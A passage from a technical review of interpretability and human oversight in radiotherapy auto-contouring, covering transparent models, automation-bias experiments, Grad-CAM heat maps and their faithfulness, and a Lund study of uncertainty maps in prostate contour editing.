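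For clinicians, the claim is that practice on a simple model makes them look for failure in other software. The threshold program's errors are poor examples of what they will meet, because they are conspicuous gaps wherever the tissue is dense, while a network's errors tend to be hard to see in its smooth outlines. A trainee who has learned to check dense tissue might even look in the wrong place. The habit of asking, before opening the scan, what about this patient might make the software fail could carry over. Only an experiment can show whether people keep up that habit with a system whose failures they cannot predict.

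The claim about departments is easier to accept, because a department tests any contouring program in much the same way. If staff tried the Royal College's 20-case test on the threshold program and none of the chosen patients had fluid around the lung, the program would pass despite its best-known fault. Staff who knew the rule would notice the omission and see why they need to add difficult patients deliberately.

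Developers could use the threshold program to test explanation methods, because they know the true reason for each label. If a method attributes the label of a voxel deep in the lung to the edge of the heart, it is wrong. Developers can't check explanations of a network this way, because they don't know the true reasons for its labels. Failing the test would be strong evidence against a method. Passing would prove little, because the program only makes one comparison per voxel and then checks which voxels connect, and a method that describes this faithfully may still misdescribe a network in which millions of weights interact.

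### The case for using transparent models in earnest

Some computer scientists would go further and use transparent models for the real decisions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models that people can follow instead of adding explanations to black boxes. Rudin reasons that an added explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the original model and could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

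Even close agreement does not show that the explanation and the model use the same information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its outputs, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The journalists' model would then have described a pattern in the outputs but not how COMPAS computed them.

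Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy, the usual defence of black boxes, requires giving up interpretability, at least when the data already consist of meaningful quantities such as age or number of arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more from being able to interpret the results, because they could then correct faults in the data and in their own assumptions.

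This part of the argument applies less well to contouring. A single voxel value means little without its neighbours, and Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. She still thinks developers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. However, the Australian comparison of atlases and networks showed that the contouring methods clinicians can most easily follow perform less well. Rudin's argument supports the view that transparent models are easier to question, but it does not show that practice on such models helps clinicians question black boxes, because she wants to replace them.

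A medical case fits the argument for practising on simple models more closely. In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several kinds of model for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home and admit the others. Caruana (2017), a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, recounts in the slides of a talk that neural networks were the most accurate, but that a model made of readable rules, trained on the same problem, had learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk.

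The pattern was real, but it reflected how hospitals treated these patients. People with asthma tended to seek care sooner, and doctors regarded them as high-risk and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care, so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk of dying. The researchers judged the networks unsafe and instead used logistic regression, which predicts risk from a weighted sum of patient characteristics.

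Caruana later returned to the problem with generalised additive models. Such a model computes a score

*β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …,

where each function *f* depends on one characteristic, such as age, and can be drawn as a graph. (Some versions add terms for pairs of characteristics.) A doctor can inspect each graph, and a developer can remove a dangerous one without rebuilding the rest. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, start from the trade-off that Rudin disputes, noting that more accurate methods are usually harder to understand. Caruana maintains in a talk abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*, that the additive models are often as accurate as fully complex ones.

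The new model showed that asthma was only part of the problem, because chest pain and heart disease also appeared to lower the risk. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of an AAAS talk, reports that the researchers believe their 1990s network had learned these patterns too. The rule-based model had not, so nobody knew to look for them. The claim about the old network is an inference, but it suggests a better use for transparent models than practice alone. Developers can train one on the same data as the network to find hazards in those data.

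The lung threshold cannot do this because it has no training data, but an atlas could to some extent. If an atlas and a network use the same reference contours, and these leave out the notch of the kidney, a clinician who opens the atlas patients' scans can see the omission and ask whether the network has copied it.

### Why people may miss a clear model's mistakes

It seems natural to expect that people who can see how a model works will catch more of its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 laypeople, whom they recruited online, and found that it can work the other way. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of Manhattan with help from a model. The simplest version used two features:

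price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

Some participants saw this formula with the prediction, and others saw only the prediction. Two other groups saw predictions from a model with eight features, one group with the formula and one without. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same rounded predictions, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

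In the first experiment, participants saw ten ordinary apartments and then two unusual ones. The last had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model's formula gives a price of $1,516,000 because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom, even when there are more bathrooms than bedrooms. A sensible participant would have estimated a much lower price than the model did.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output, but they followed its ordinary predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. For the apartment with three bathrooms, participants who saw either formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who saw no formula (*p* = 0.003). For the less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, how far people moved from the model's price did not differ significantly.

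The later experiments repeated the test with changes.

| Experiment | Participants | Change | Did people who saw a formula correct the three-bathroom price less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, to match typical American ones | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants saw a warning about the unusual layout | Yes without the warning; no significant difference with it |

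Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula overloaded people with numbers, so they overlooked the strange layout. Anchoring may have contributed in the first two experiments. Participants in those experiments had to guess the model's output before giving their own price, and those who knew the formula guessed the inflated figure more accurately. The fourth experiment dropped that step and the effect remained, which favours the overload explanation.

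Oncologists have different training from these participants and do a different task. A contour is drawn directly on the scan used to check it, while the participants had to divide their attention between the price formula and the apartment's details. The experiments also used one type of model in one domain. Even so, they count against the assumption that understanding a model automatically makes people better at catching its errors. In the lung example, a trainee who knows the rule might see the gap where fluid has collected, recognise why the gap is there, and move on without correcting it.

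The same study supports the claim about testing, since Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design the odd apartments because they could read the formula and see that it overvalued bathrooms. Transparency helped the people looking for weaknesses in the model but hindered those trying to price an apartment. In a hospital, those roles correspond roughly to the physicist who tests the software and the clinician who reviews a contour in the middle of a working day. The researchers suggest that software should warn users of unusual cases, ask them for their own estimate first, and hide the model's workings until they ask to see them.

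### Simple tools that still shaped the contour

An experiment in Toulouse studied between-slice interpolation, a contouring tool that is about as easy to follow as the lung threshold. It outlines a tumour on one slice by working out a shape midway between the nearest outlines above and below. It will predictably miss a bulge that appears only on that slice.

Five physicians, three of them residents, outlined the brain tumours of three patients. On each slice they could draw by hand or start from an interpolated outline. Of the 280 outlines analysed, across 56 slices, 136 had started from interpolation. These resembled one another more than the hand-drawn ones did. The largest gap between two physicians' outlines was smaller by 0.9 to 2.7 millimetres on average, depending on the patient, but the average distance between outlines fell by only 0.2 to 0.5 millimetres, which is less than the accuracy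 of treatment.

The physicians may have chosen interpolation on the easier slices, where they would have agreed anyway. There was also no reference contour, so closer agreement could mean that everyone had accepted the same small error.

Records of the physicians' work show that they corrected hand-drawn and interpolated outlines about equally often, 47% and 48% of the time. They went back to every hand-drawn outline for another look, but never went back to 15% of the interpolated ones, even though they knew exactly how the tool worked. They had viewed those outlines for 0.6 seconds on average. One physician accounted for 13 of the 20 outlines in this group, so the pattern may reflect a personal habit more than a general effect.

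At Careggi University Hospital in Florence, Casati, Piffer and colleagues (2022) tested an atlas they had built from 55 pelvic scans (*Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool*). Five oncologists with 5 to 15 years of experience contoured six patients by hand and also edited the atlas's contours for the same patients. They did both tasks twice, at least three weeks apart. Editing took 19.5 minutes on average, 45% less than the 35.5 minutes for contouring by hand. The edited contours also varied less between oncologists than the hand-drawn ones.

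To find out whether the atlas had biased the oncologists, the researchers later had four of them judge contours without knowing who had drawn them or how. The oncologists marked each contour as acceptable or needing correction, and the researchers compared the verdicts on each oncologist's own manual and edited contours. The oncologists accepted both contours in 81 of the 96 pairs and rejected both in 3. They accepted only the edited contour in 8 pairs and only the manual one in 4, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.39).

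The test was unlikely to detect a modest bias because it depends on only the 12 pairs with different verdicts, and a split of 10 to 2 or wider was needed for significance at the usual 5% level. Casati and colleagues acknowledge that any bias was not detectable in a sample of this size, but they conclude simply that they found none. An oncologist who overlooks an error while editing may also overlook it when judging, and the atlas contours contained no deliberately inserted errors that could reveal this.

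### Teaching, AI assistance and trainees

The largest of these contouring studies included teaching. In *Potential of E-Learning Interventions and Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Contouring Skills in Radiotherapy* (2024), Rasmussen, Akbarov and colleagues report a randomised trial with 97 radiation oncologists from 23 institutions in low- and middle-income countries. Participants were asked to contour eight organs on one head and neck scan in each of four rounds. A teaching session on contouring guidelines and AI-assisted contouring followed the first round. The institutions in one group used AI contours throughout, while the others drew by hand for two rounds and then switched to AI.

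AI assistance improved contour quality more than teaching did. Before any teaching, it raised the median Dice score, measured against an expert consensus, on five of the eight organs, by between 0.02 for the jaw and 0.10 for the oral cavity. It also saved 6.6 minutes on the jaw. Teaching without AI raised the score on only two organs, the oral cavity by 0.05 and the thyroid by 0.04, and participants tended to take longer over both. With AI, teaching raised the scores for the same two organs and saved time, perhaps because the software already followed the guidelines and participants who had learned them saw less to change.

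Participants accepted 335 AI contours (24%) without editing them. Only 30% of these had a higher Dice score than the average for the same case and group, which suggests that further editing would often have helped. But AI almost eliminated very poor contours. Only 0.2% of contours made with AI had a Dice score below 0.4, compared with 2.5% of manual contours, five of which missed the organ completely.

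These results favour AI assistance when the software finds the right organ. Rasmussen and colleagues say it remains unknown how wrong an AI contour must be before clinicians notice and return to drawing by hand. Their teaching also concerned what a correct contour looks like, rather than how a program produces one and where it will fail. The group that began by hand moved from a method they fully controlled to one they could not inspect, but drawing by hand is not practice in questioning a model. The trial was also not designed to measure whether this move made them better at catching errors.

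*AI Auto-Segmentation Narrows the Gap Between Trainee and Attending Contours* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a smaller randomised trial involving 36 patients having prostate brachytherapy, in which doctors place the radiation source inside the body. Sixteen learners, mostly residents, outlined the prostate on ultrasound images, which each had worked with in fewer than 20 cases. With AI assistance, they finished about six minutes sooner and their contours were closer to those an experienced physician approved. The least experienced residents gained the most.

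The approved contour in each case was the learner's own contour after the experienced physician had corrected it. If the physician left a plausible but slightly wrong AI contour alone, the measured agreement would therefore have increased. The main outcome also measured learners' work while they had help, so it can't show what they learned about prostate anatomy or whether they would recognise a bad AI contour.

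In Applied Radiation Oncology's *Auto-Contouring in Residency* (2025), a resident at the University of Florida writes that some residency programmes allow auto-contouring freely, some prohibit it, and some make new residents contour by hand first. Her supervisors advised her to draw the organs herself for the first few plans at each new disease site and then compare her work with the AI's. She found this an effective way to learn anatomy, though she wonders whether she now relies on the software too much. The method resembles the third apartment-price experiment, in which people made their own estimates before seeing the model and the disadvantage of the clear formula disappeared.

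The commentary also cites a survey at one institution where teaching staff had found mistakes in auto-contours and were unsure whether the residents knew about them. The residents believed the software had improved their understanding of anatomy. These are opinions, and they conflict, so a programme would need to test error detection directly rather than ask trainees how confident they feel.

Another approach is to have trainees practise on known faults. In *Virtual Dosimetrists*, Gay, Netherton and colleagues (2025) built what they call a flight simulator for reviewing dose plans. They deliberately worsened 53 clinician-approved head and neck plans, so that organs received more dose than necessary, and trained a model on the results. The model can produce a flawed dose distribution for a new patient in about seven seconds. The trainee looks for the fault and types an instruction, such as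 to lower the mean dose to the oesophagus, and the model returns a revised version. Gay and colleagues tested how accurately the model changed the dose, but not whether trainees became better reviewers.

The simulator works on dose plans, but the same method could be used for contours, and it is a serious alternative to the lung threshold. An instructor who inserts an error into a network's contour knows where it is, so trainees get reliable feedback while practising on the kind of outline they will review at work. They do not practise reasoning from a model's rule to its failures, but that matters less if they will never know the network's rule.

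None of these contouring studies tested whether practice at questioning a simple program transfers to questioning a complex one. A suitable trial could randomly assign trainees to practise on the threshold program, on network contours with seeded errors, or on neither. All would then review new network contours, with different seeded errors, under normal time pressure. The threshold program would justify a place in training only if trainees who practised on it found more errors than those with no extra practice, and at least as many as those who practised on network contours.

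## Heat maps of what a contouring network used

Nobody can read a neural network's rule as they would a threshold, but software can estimate which parts of a scan the output depended on and colour them. These heat maps are the most widely used explanations in radiology, according to the review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026). Most of the methods come from classification, where a network gives one answer for a whole image. Gipiškis, Tsai and Kurasova (2024) point out in *Explainable AI (XAI) in image segmentation in medicine, industry, and beyond* that segmentation has had much less attention.

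Radiotherapy researchers have started to work on the problem. *An explainable deep learning pipeline for multi-modal multi-organ medical image segmentation* describes an attempt to build an explainable system for outlining the prostate and the left ventricle of the heart, motivated by the concern that poor understanding of networks can keep them out of routine use. Strijbis, Gurney-Champion and colleagues (2025) examined explainability for the organs around the throat and jaw in *Interpreting convolutional neural network explainability for head-and-neck cancer radiotherapy organ-at-risk segmentation*. Strijbis presented the work in Vienna in May 2025 at ESTRO's *Validation and application of autosegmentation* (2025), a session of eight four-minute talks. It was the only talk with explainability in its title. The others covered topics such as time savings, quality monitoring and whether software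 biases the clinician.

Clinicians have good reason to want an explanation of automated contours in the head and neck, where the organs are small and close together and dental fillings leave bright and dark streaks across the scan.

### How Grad-CAM builds a map

Selvaraju and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), for classification in 2017. Vinogradova and colleagues extended it to segmentation as Seg-Grad-CAM in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping* (2020). Both versions use a network's feature maps, each of which is a grid of numbers that one filter in a layer produces.

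A classifier has a single score to explain, but a contouring network has one for every voxel. The user therefore begins by choosing a set of voxels *M*, which can be a single voxel, part of an organ or all of it. The program adds up their scores *z* for the organ, before converting them to probabilities:

*y* = Σ *z*(*v*), summed over the voxels *v* in *M*.

The user also chooses a layer. For every position *i* in every feature map *A*ₖ of that layer, the program computes the gradient ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*), which is how fast the summed score would change if that one number rose slightly and the others stayed the same. Training software makes the same kind of calculation when it adjusts weights, so this step is quick. The program then averages the gradients over all *N* positions to get one weight for each feature map:

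*α*ₖ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*).

Finally it multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results and replaces negative values with zero:

*H*(*i*) = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ(*i*)).

The program enlarges *H* to the size of the scan and lays it over the image in colour.

Suppose a layer has only two feature maps with four positions each, and *M* is the parotid gland, the large salivary gland in front of the ear. Map 1 responds to soft tissue and map 2 to metal streaks. (Features in real networks seldom have such a clear meaning.)

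| | Tooth with filling | Parotid gland | Muscle | Spine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1: value | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Map 1: gradient | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Map 2: value | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Map 2: gradient | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | −1 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Heat map | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |

The gradients of map 1 average 4/4 = 1 and those of map 2 average −2/4 = −0.5. At the gland, the weighted sum is 1 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5.

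The spine is misleadingly the brightest position. Both gradients there are zero, so a small change at the spine would not affect the gland's score. Map 1 got its weight from gradients at the gland, but the averaging step applied that weight everywhere, including the spine, where map 1 has a high value. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) notes that Draelos and Carin demonstrated this fault in Grad-CAM in 2021 and that the segmentation version inherits it. The paper proposes a variant that skips the averaging and multiplies each value by its own gradient, and tries it on street scenes, kidney scans and dental X-rays. In the example, the products add up to −4 at the tooth, 12 at the gland and 0 elsewhere, so the spine is no longer highlighted.

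The standard formula removes negative values, so the tooth goes dark too, even though the metal streaks there lowered the gland's score. An oncologist who wants to know why the software drew the gland too small would need to see this effect, which requires a second map of the negative values.

Adding up a map's values provides a partial check on it. *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a study of images for self-driving cars, states that the contributions of all positions should sum to the score they explain. If the gland's score were just the sum of each value times its gradient, it would be 12 − 4 = 8. The products match this score if the −4 is included, but the Grad-CAM map sums to 7. A method called Integrated Gradients meets a similar condition by design, since its contributions sum to the difference between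 the scores for the real image and a baseline image. But a map can add up correctly and still point to the wrong places, since assigning 2 to each of the four positions would also give 8.

### Why contouring is a hard case

A parotid gland of 25 cubic centimetres contains more than 8,000 voxels if each measures 1 by 1 by 3 millimetres. A map for the whole gland combines the reasons for all their labels, most of which nobody disputes. If the oncologist doubts a patch of 200 voxels at the lower end, the map probably won't show what is different about that patch, because it supplies only about 2% of the terms in *y*.

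Choosing only the doubtful patch solves this problem but creates another when the software has left tissue out. *Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* (2025), which concerns growths in the bowel, takes the common approach of summing the scores over the region that the network predicted. That region excludes any tissue the network missed, so the map does not explain the omission. To get a map for the missing tissue, a clinician would have to mark it first, so the map could help to diagnose the error only after the clinician had found it.

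The choice of layer matters even more. In a standard U-Net, the last step computes each voxel's score from the final feature maps at that same voxel:

*z*(*i*) = *b* + Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ(*i*),

where *b* and the *w*ₖ are weights set in training. Raising the feature *A*ₖ(*i*) slightly changes *y* at the rate *w*ₖ if voxel *i* is in *M*, and has no effect otherwise. If *M* holds *m* of the *N* voxels, the averaged weight is *α*ₖ = (*m*/*N*)*w*ₖ, and the heat map becomes

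*H*(*i*) = (*m*/*N*) × max(0, *z*(*i*) − *b*).

Apart from the constants, this is the score from which the program draws the contour. The heat map is therefore bright where the network scored the organ highly and dark where it did not, regardless of what the network used to arrive at those scores. The map is also the same whether one chooses a voxel at the top of the gland or one at the bottom.

The polyp study took its maps from the final layers of the decoder and presents them as showing the regions that contributed to the predicted polyp, with background artefacts excluded. In a network with the standard last step, a map from the last layer would highlight the predicted polyp and leave out the background even if an artefact had caused the prediction.

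Heat maps from deeper layers of the network can be more informative. *Gastro-Intestinal Tract Segmentation Using an Explainable 3D Unet* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers applied Seg-Grad-CAM to a U-Net trained on street scenes. In the first layers, the heat maps followed edges. At the bottleneck, the coarse layer between encoder and decoder, the heat map for the sky highlighted trees. The network had apparently used the trees to locate the sky, which nobody could have learned from the sky's outline.

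These deeper maps, however, are coarse. If an encoder has five stages and halves the grid's resolution between stages, each position at the bottleneck covers 16 voxels along each axis, or 16 millimetres if the voxels are 1 millimetre wide. An oncologist who disputes 3 millimetres of a gland's edge would see a smooth blob several times that size. A map from the bottleneck also leaves out the fine detail that passes through the skip connections.

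### What a useful map might reveal

As the examples of the trees and the sky suggest, heat maps could show when a contouring network relies on something outside the organ. This reliance is not necessarily a fault. Contouring guidelines commonly end the brainstem at the tip of the second neck vertebra, so a network that used this bone would be doing what a careful person does. A physicist who knew the network relied on the bone could still predict problems for patients whose vertebra is damaged or obscured by metal.

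Other clues are accidents of the training data. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes networks that detected a collapsed lung on chest radiographs by relying on the drain that doctors insert to treat it. Some mammography networks have learned features specific to one manufacturer's machines. A contouring network might likewise find the bladder by its catheter. Its contours would look excellent as long as the test patients had catheters. A bottleneck map with a bright spot on the tube could alert developers to the problem before the software is used on a patient without one.

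A team that checked its own nnU-Net found that contours of the oral cavity were worse in patients whose scans had metal artefacts (ESTRO, 2025). The surface Dice score, which measures how much of two contours' surfaces lie within a set distance of each other, was 0.78 with artefacts and 0.83 without (*p* < 0.001). The team suspected that the training data contained too few such scans.

A heat map cannot show what the training data lacked, and counting the scans would be a better way to find out. It might help with the narrower question of whether the network mistakes the streaks for anatomy or fails to detect an edge that they cover. Physicists could select the voxels where the contour went wrong and check whether the streaks stand out in the positive or negative values. Only editing out the streaks and running the network again would confirm the answer, but the map can help physicists choose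 which of many possible edits to try.

### Testing whether a map is faithful

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test of faithfulness in 2018. They took a trained image classifier and replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. A map that explains what the network has learned should change beyond recognition once the learned weights are gone. Grad-CAM's maps did change, but maps from some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, barely changed and resembled the output of an edge detector.

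Another test removes the region that the map highlights and measures how far the score falls. The result depends on what replaces the missing voxels. Filling them with air creates a hole in the image of the neck. The training scans had no such holes, so the hole may affect the network's output more than the loss of information does. A fill that resembles the surrounding tissue is safer, though it may keep some of the information the test is meant to remove.

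Researchers also compare heat maps with regions that experts have marked as important, which shows only whether the maps look right.

For contouring, a heat map can pass all of these tests and still give the clinician no information beyond the contour. Suppose a developer discards the explanation method and simply colours in the auto-contour. Randomising the network's weights changes the contour, so the coloured shape changes too. Removing that shape from the scan removes the organ, so the score falls sharply. Experts agree that the coloured region is important, because it is the organ.

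A fairer test would therefore compare the heat map with the auto-contour itself and focus on what the map highlights outside the contour. If a map for the lower edge of the parotid gland highlights the angle of the jaw, researchers could replace a patch of the scan there and measure how far the contour's lower edge moves. They could then do the same with a patch that the map left dark, of equal size and equally far from the gland. If replacing the highlighted patch moved the edge much more across many patients, the map would have correctly identified something the network uses. Developers could also test the map on a network that relies on a known cue. For example, they could train a network on scans in which a small marker always sits beside one organ, confirm that the contour fails without the marker, and check whether the map highlights it.

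*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns that when different methods produce very different maps of the same case, trusting the one that fits clinical intuition is confirmation bias and defeats the purpose of checking. It advises clinicians to look at validation data, raise the discrepancy with the vendor or the hospital's informatics team, and rely on their own judgment of the case, which for contours means going back to the scan.

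### The claims made for XAI-MRI

Developers often claim much more for heat maps than they have tested. *XAI-MRI* (Farhan, Khalid and Manzoor, 2025) describes a system that outlines brain tumours on magnetic resonance images. It combines two U-Nets, each trained on a different pair of image types. The researchers developed and tested it on 369 patients from a public collection, keeping 15% (about 55) for the final test. They added Grad-CAM heat maps and a web page where specialists can correct the outlines, and the corrections are used for further training.

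Farhan and colleagues state that the heat maps give clinicians useful information about how the model made its decision and increase their confidence in such systems. Their evidence is one figure of example images in which the maps highlight the tumour. But the formula for the last layer shows that a map can do this merely by reproducing the outline. They did not randomise the weights, remove the highlighted regions or compare the maps with experts' markings. They also did not test with clinicians whether the maps increased confidence or exposed mistakes, and they leave evaluation with physicians to future work.

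The system's accuracy is also less clear than its headline Dice score of 0.977 suggests. The paper reports a mean IoU of 0.601 as well. IoU, or intersection over union, divides the volume that two outlines share by the total volume they cover, and for any one pair of outlines

IoU = Dice / (2 − Dice),

so a Dice score of 0.977 corresponds to an IoU of about 0.96. The likeliest explanation for the gap is that the Dice score pools all voxels, most of which are healthy tissue or empty space and easy to label, while the mean IoU gives small tumour regions the same weight as the background. The other results fit this reading. A U-Net that used only one type of image had a Dice score of 0.955 and a mean IoU of 0.319. A rival system that Farhan and colleagues cite, which reported each part of the tumour separately on the same collection, had Dice scores between 0.78 and 0.91.

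Raising clinicians' confidence in the tumour outlines could do harm if some of the outlines are poor. A trial like those researchers have run with doctors in diagnosis would show whether it does.

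## The Lund experiment: showing oncologists where the model is unsure

At Skåne University Hospital in Lund, Sweden, four radiation oncologists corrected the same auto-contours twice, first with only the scan and the contour, then also with an uncertainty map, which colours each voxel by the model's uncertainty about its label. Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues, who reported the experiment in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation* (2025), believe it was the first study of how such a map changes what oncologists do in a clinical setting.

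An uncertainty map gives an oncologist some idea of where a line may be wrong. It can't show why the line runs where it does, which is what a heat map is meant to show, but it may be more useful to somebody checking dozens of slices.

### How ten networks make one map

Rogowski and colleagues trained nnU-Nets on MRI scans of 434 of the hospital's prostate cancer patients. One model outlined the prostate, which was the CTV for these patients, and another outlined the rectum. Each model consisted of ten versions of the network. The researchers divided the patients into ten groups and left out a different group when training each version, so every version learned from about 390 patients. On a new scan, each version estimates the probability that each voxel belongs to the organ. The program averages these probabilities and draws the contour around the voxels whose average is above 0.5.

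The map uses the same ten numbers to show how far apart the versions are. For each voxel the program computes the sample standard deviation

*s* = √( Σⱼ (*p*ⱼ − *p̄*)² / 9 ),

where *p*ⱼ is the probability from version *j* and *p̄* is the average of all ten. Suppose five versions give a voxel 0.1 and the other five give it 0.9. The average is 0.5 and every version is 0.4 away from it. The squared differences are 0.16 each and add up to 1.6. Dividing by 9 gives 0.178, and the square root is about 0.42.

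| Probabilities from the ten versions | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten of 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Nine of 0.9 and one of 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Five of 0.9 and five of 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Ten of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Ten of 0.02, for a voxel that is really in the prostate | 0.02 | 0 |

The planning software displayed these values in rainbow colours, from blue at 0 to red at 0.5. A voxel is blue whenever all ten versions agree. This includes voxels that all ten give a 0.5 probability of belonging to the prostate, which is maximum uncertainty, and voxels that all ten label wrongly with high confidence.

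Confident errors of this kind are a real possibility because the versions are so similar. Any two share eight of their nine groups of training patients, and all ten were trained on contours drawn at the same hospital to the same guideline. If those contours had consistently stopped one slice short at the lower end of the prostate, all ten versions would probably stop there too, and the map would show no uncertainty there.

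The probabilities are also unreliable. In a well-calibrated network, about 90% of the voxels given a probability of 0.9 would belong to the organ. According to *Automated confidence estimation in deep learning auto‐segmentation for brain organs at risk*, networks' probabilities are typically poorly calibrated and high for most voxels. Rogowski and colleagues accept that their estimates have this weakness but consider them good enough for many purposes.

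Many earlier studies used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a single network several times on the same scan and switches off a random selection of its units each time. This avoids training ten versions, but the computer still has to process every new scan repeatedly. Huet-Dastarac, van Acht and colleagues (2024) point out in *Quantifying and visualising uncertainty in deep learning-based segmentation for radiation therapy* that the resulting delay is an obstacle in online adaptive radiotherapy. Researchers are working on methods that need only one run.

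### Missing data and unclear images

A network's contour may be uncertain because the training data included too few similar patients. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and developers can reduce it by adding such patients to the data. The contour may also be uncertain because the edge is blurred on the scan, or because the experts who drew the training contours disagreed about where it lies. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and adding more scans does not remove it.

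The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. An oncologist who knew that the software had been trained on hardly any patients with a stent could draw the organ by hand instead of using its contour. If the organ's edge is blurred on the scan, drawing by hand would not make it clearer, so it would make more sense to look at another type of scan or ask a colleague.

A common way to separate the two starts from this identity, which holds for any voxel:

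*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ) + average of (*p*ⱼ − *p̄*)².

The left side measures the total uncertainty about the label and is largest, at 0.25, when *p̄* is 0.5. On the right, the *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ) term measures how uncertain each version is on its own, and researchers use it to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. The (*p*ⱼ − *p̄*)² term measures how much the versions' values differ, and it serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. With five values of 0.1 and five of 0.9, the total of 0.25 divides into 0.09 and 0.16. With ten values of 0.5, the total is also 0.25, but all of it comes from the first term.

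The Lund map shows only disagreement, since its value is the square root of that term, except that it divides by 9 instead of 10. In theory it should therefore mostly reflect missing data. Rogowski and colleagues describe it as a mixture of both kinds of uncertainty, and in practice they are probably right, because ten versions of the model will place a blurred edge at ten slightly different positions, and the voxels between the innermost and outermost positions will show up as uncertain. An oncologist looking at a red patch cannot tell which kind of uncertainty caused it.

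The study also could not test whether the map can warn of missing training data, because the researchers excluded anyone with a metal hip implant from both the training and test sets. The test patients therefore closely resembled those the networks were trained on.

### Two rounds of editing

The test set was 35 consecutive patients. Five oncologists from the hospital agreed to take part, but one withdrew before the start for lack of time. The other four had 7, 9, 11 and 18 years of contouring experience. They met beforehand to agree on how to contour, and the researchers asked them not to discuss the patients with one another afterwards.

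In the first round, each oncologist went through the 35 patients in a different random order. They rated the quality of each auto-contour on a four-point scale, edited it where necessary, rated their confidence in the result on a five-point scale, and recorded the time they had spent on each patient. Under the instructions, deviations below 1 millimetre for the prostate and 2 millimetres for the rectum counted as negligible.

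After at least four weeks, the oncologists received the same unedited auto-contours again, this time with the map. They could blend the map with the scan in any proportion, much as they would overlay a positron emission tomography (PET) scan on a CT scan. They edited the contours in the hospital's usual planning software and could not see their earlier answers.

Three of the four worked faster in the second round. The fourth, called B in the study, estimated seven minutes per patient in both rounds instead of timing the work, so B's times cannot show whether the map affected speed. The table shows these times beside the changes to the prostate contour. The agreement figures are median surface Dice scores with a tolerance of 1 millimetre, taken from a preprint of the study, *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation*.

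| Oncologist | Median time without the map | Time saved with the map | Agreement with the auto-contour, without and with the map | Confidence in the final prostate contour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7 min (estimate) | None (estimate) | 0.95, 0.96 | No significant change |
| C | 4.5 min | 0.7 min (15%) | 0.93, 0.96 | No significant change |
| D | 7.0 min | 1.0 min (14%) | 0.93, 0.96 | Lower |
| E | 6.0 min | 2.0 min (33%) | 0.91, 0.99 | Higher |

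All four oncologists changed fewer prostate voxels in the second round. Rogowski and colleagues sorted the changed voxels by their value on the map and found the largest drop, by half, in the band from 0 to 0.1, where the versions agreed best. They had expected the map to draw the oncologists towards areas of high uncertainty, but it seems mainly to have kept them from editing areas of low uncertainty. The number of changed voxels in the rectum showed no clear trend.

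With the map, some ratings rose and others fell. The researchers compared the rounds using a statistic that is 0.5 when there is no difference, higher when ratings rise and lower when they fall. E rated the prostate auto-contours better with the map (0.63), although the auto-contours had not changed. D rated the rectum auto-contours worse (0.37) and was less confident in the final contours of both organs. Overall, the four rated the rectum contours slightly lower and were slightly less confident in their prostate contours (both 0.44). Rogowski and colleagues do not expect differences of this size to matter much clinically.

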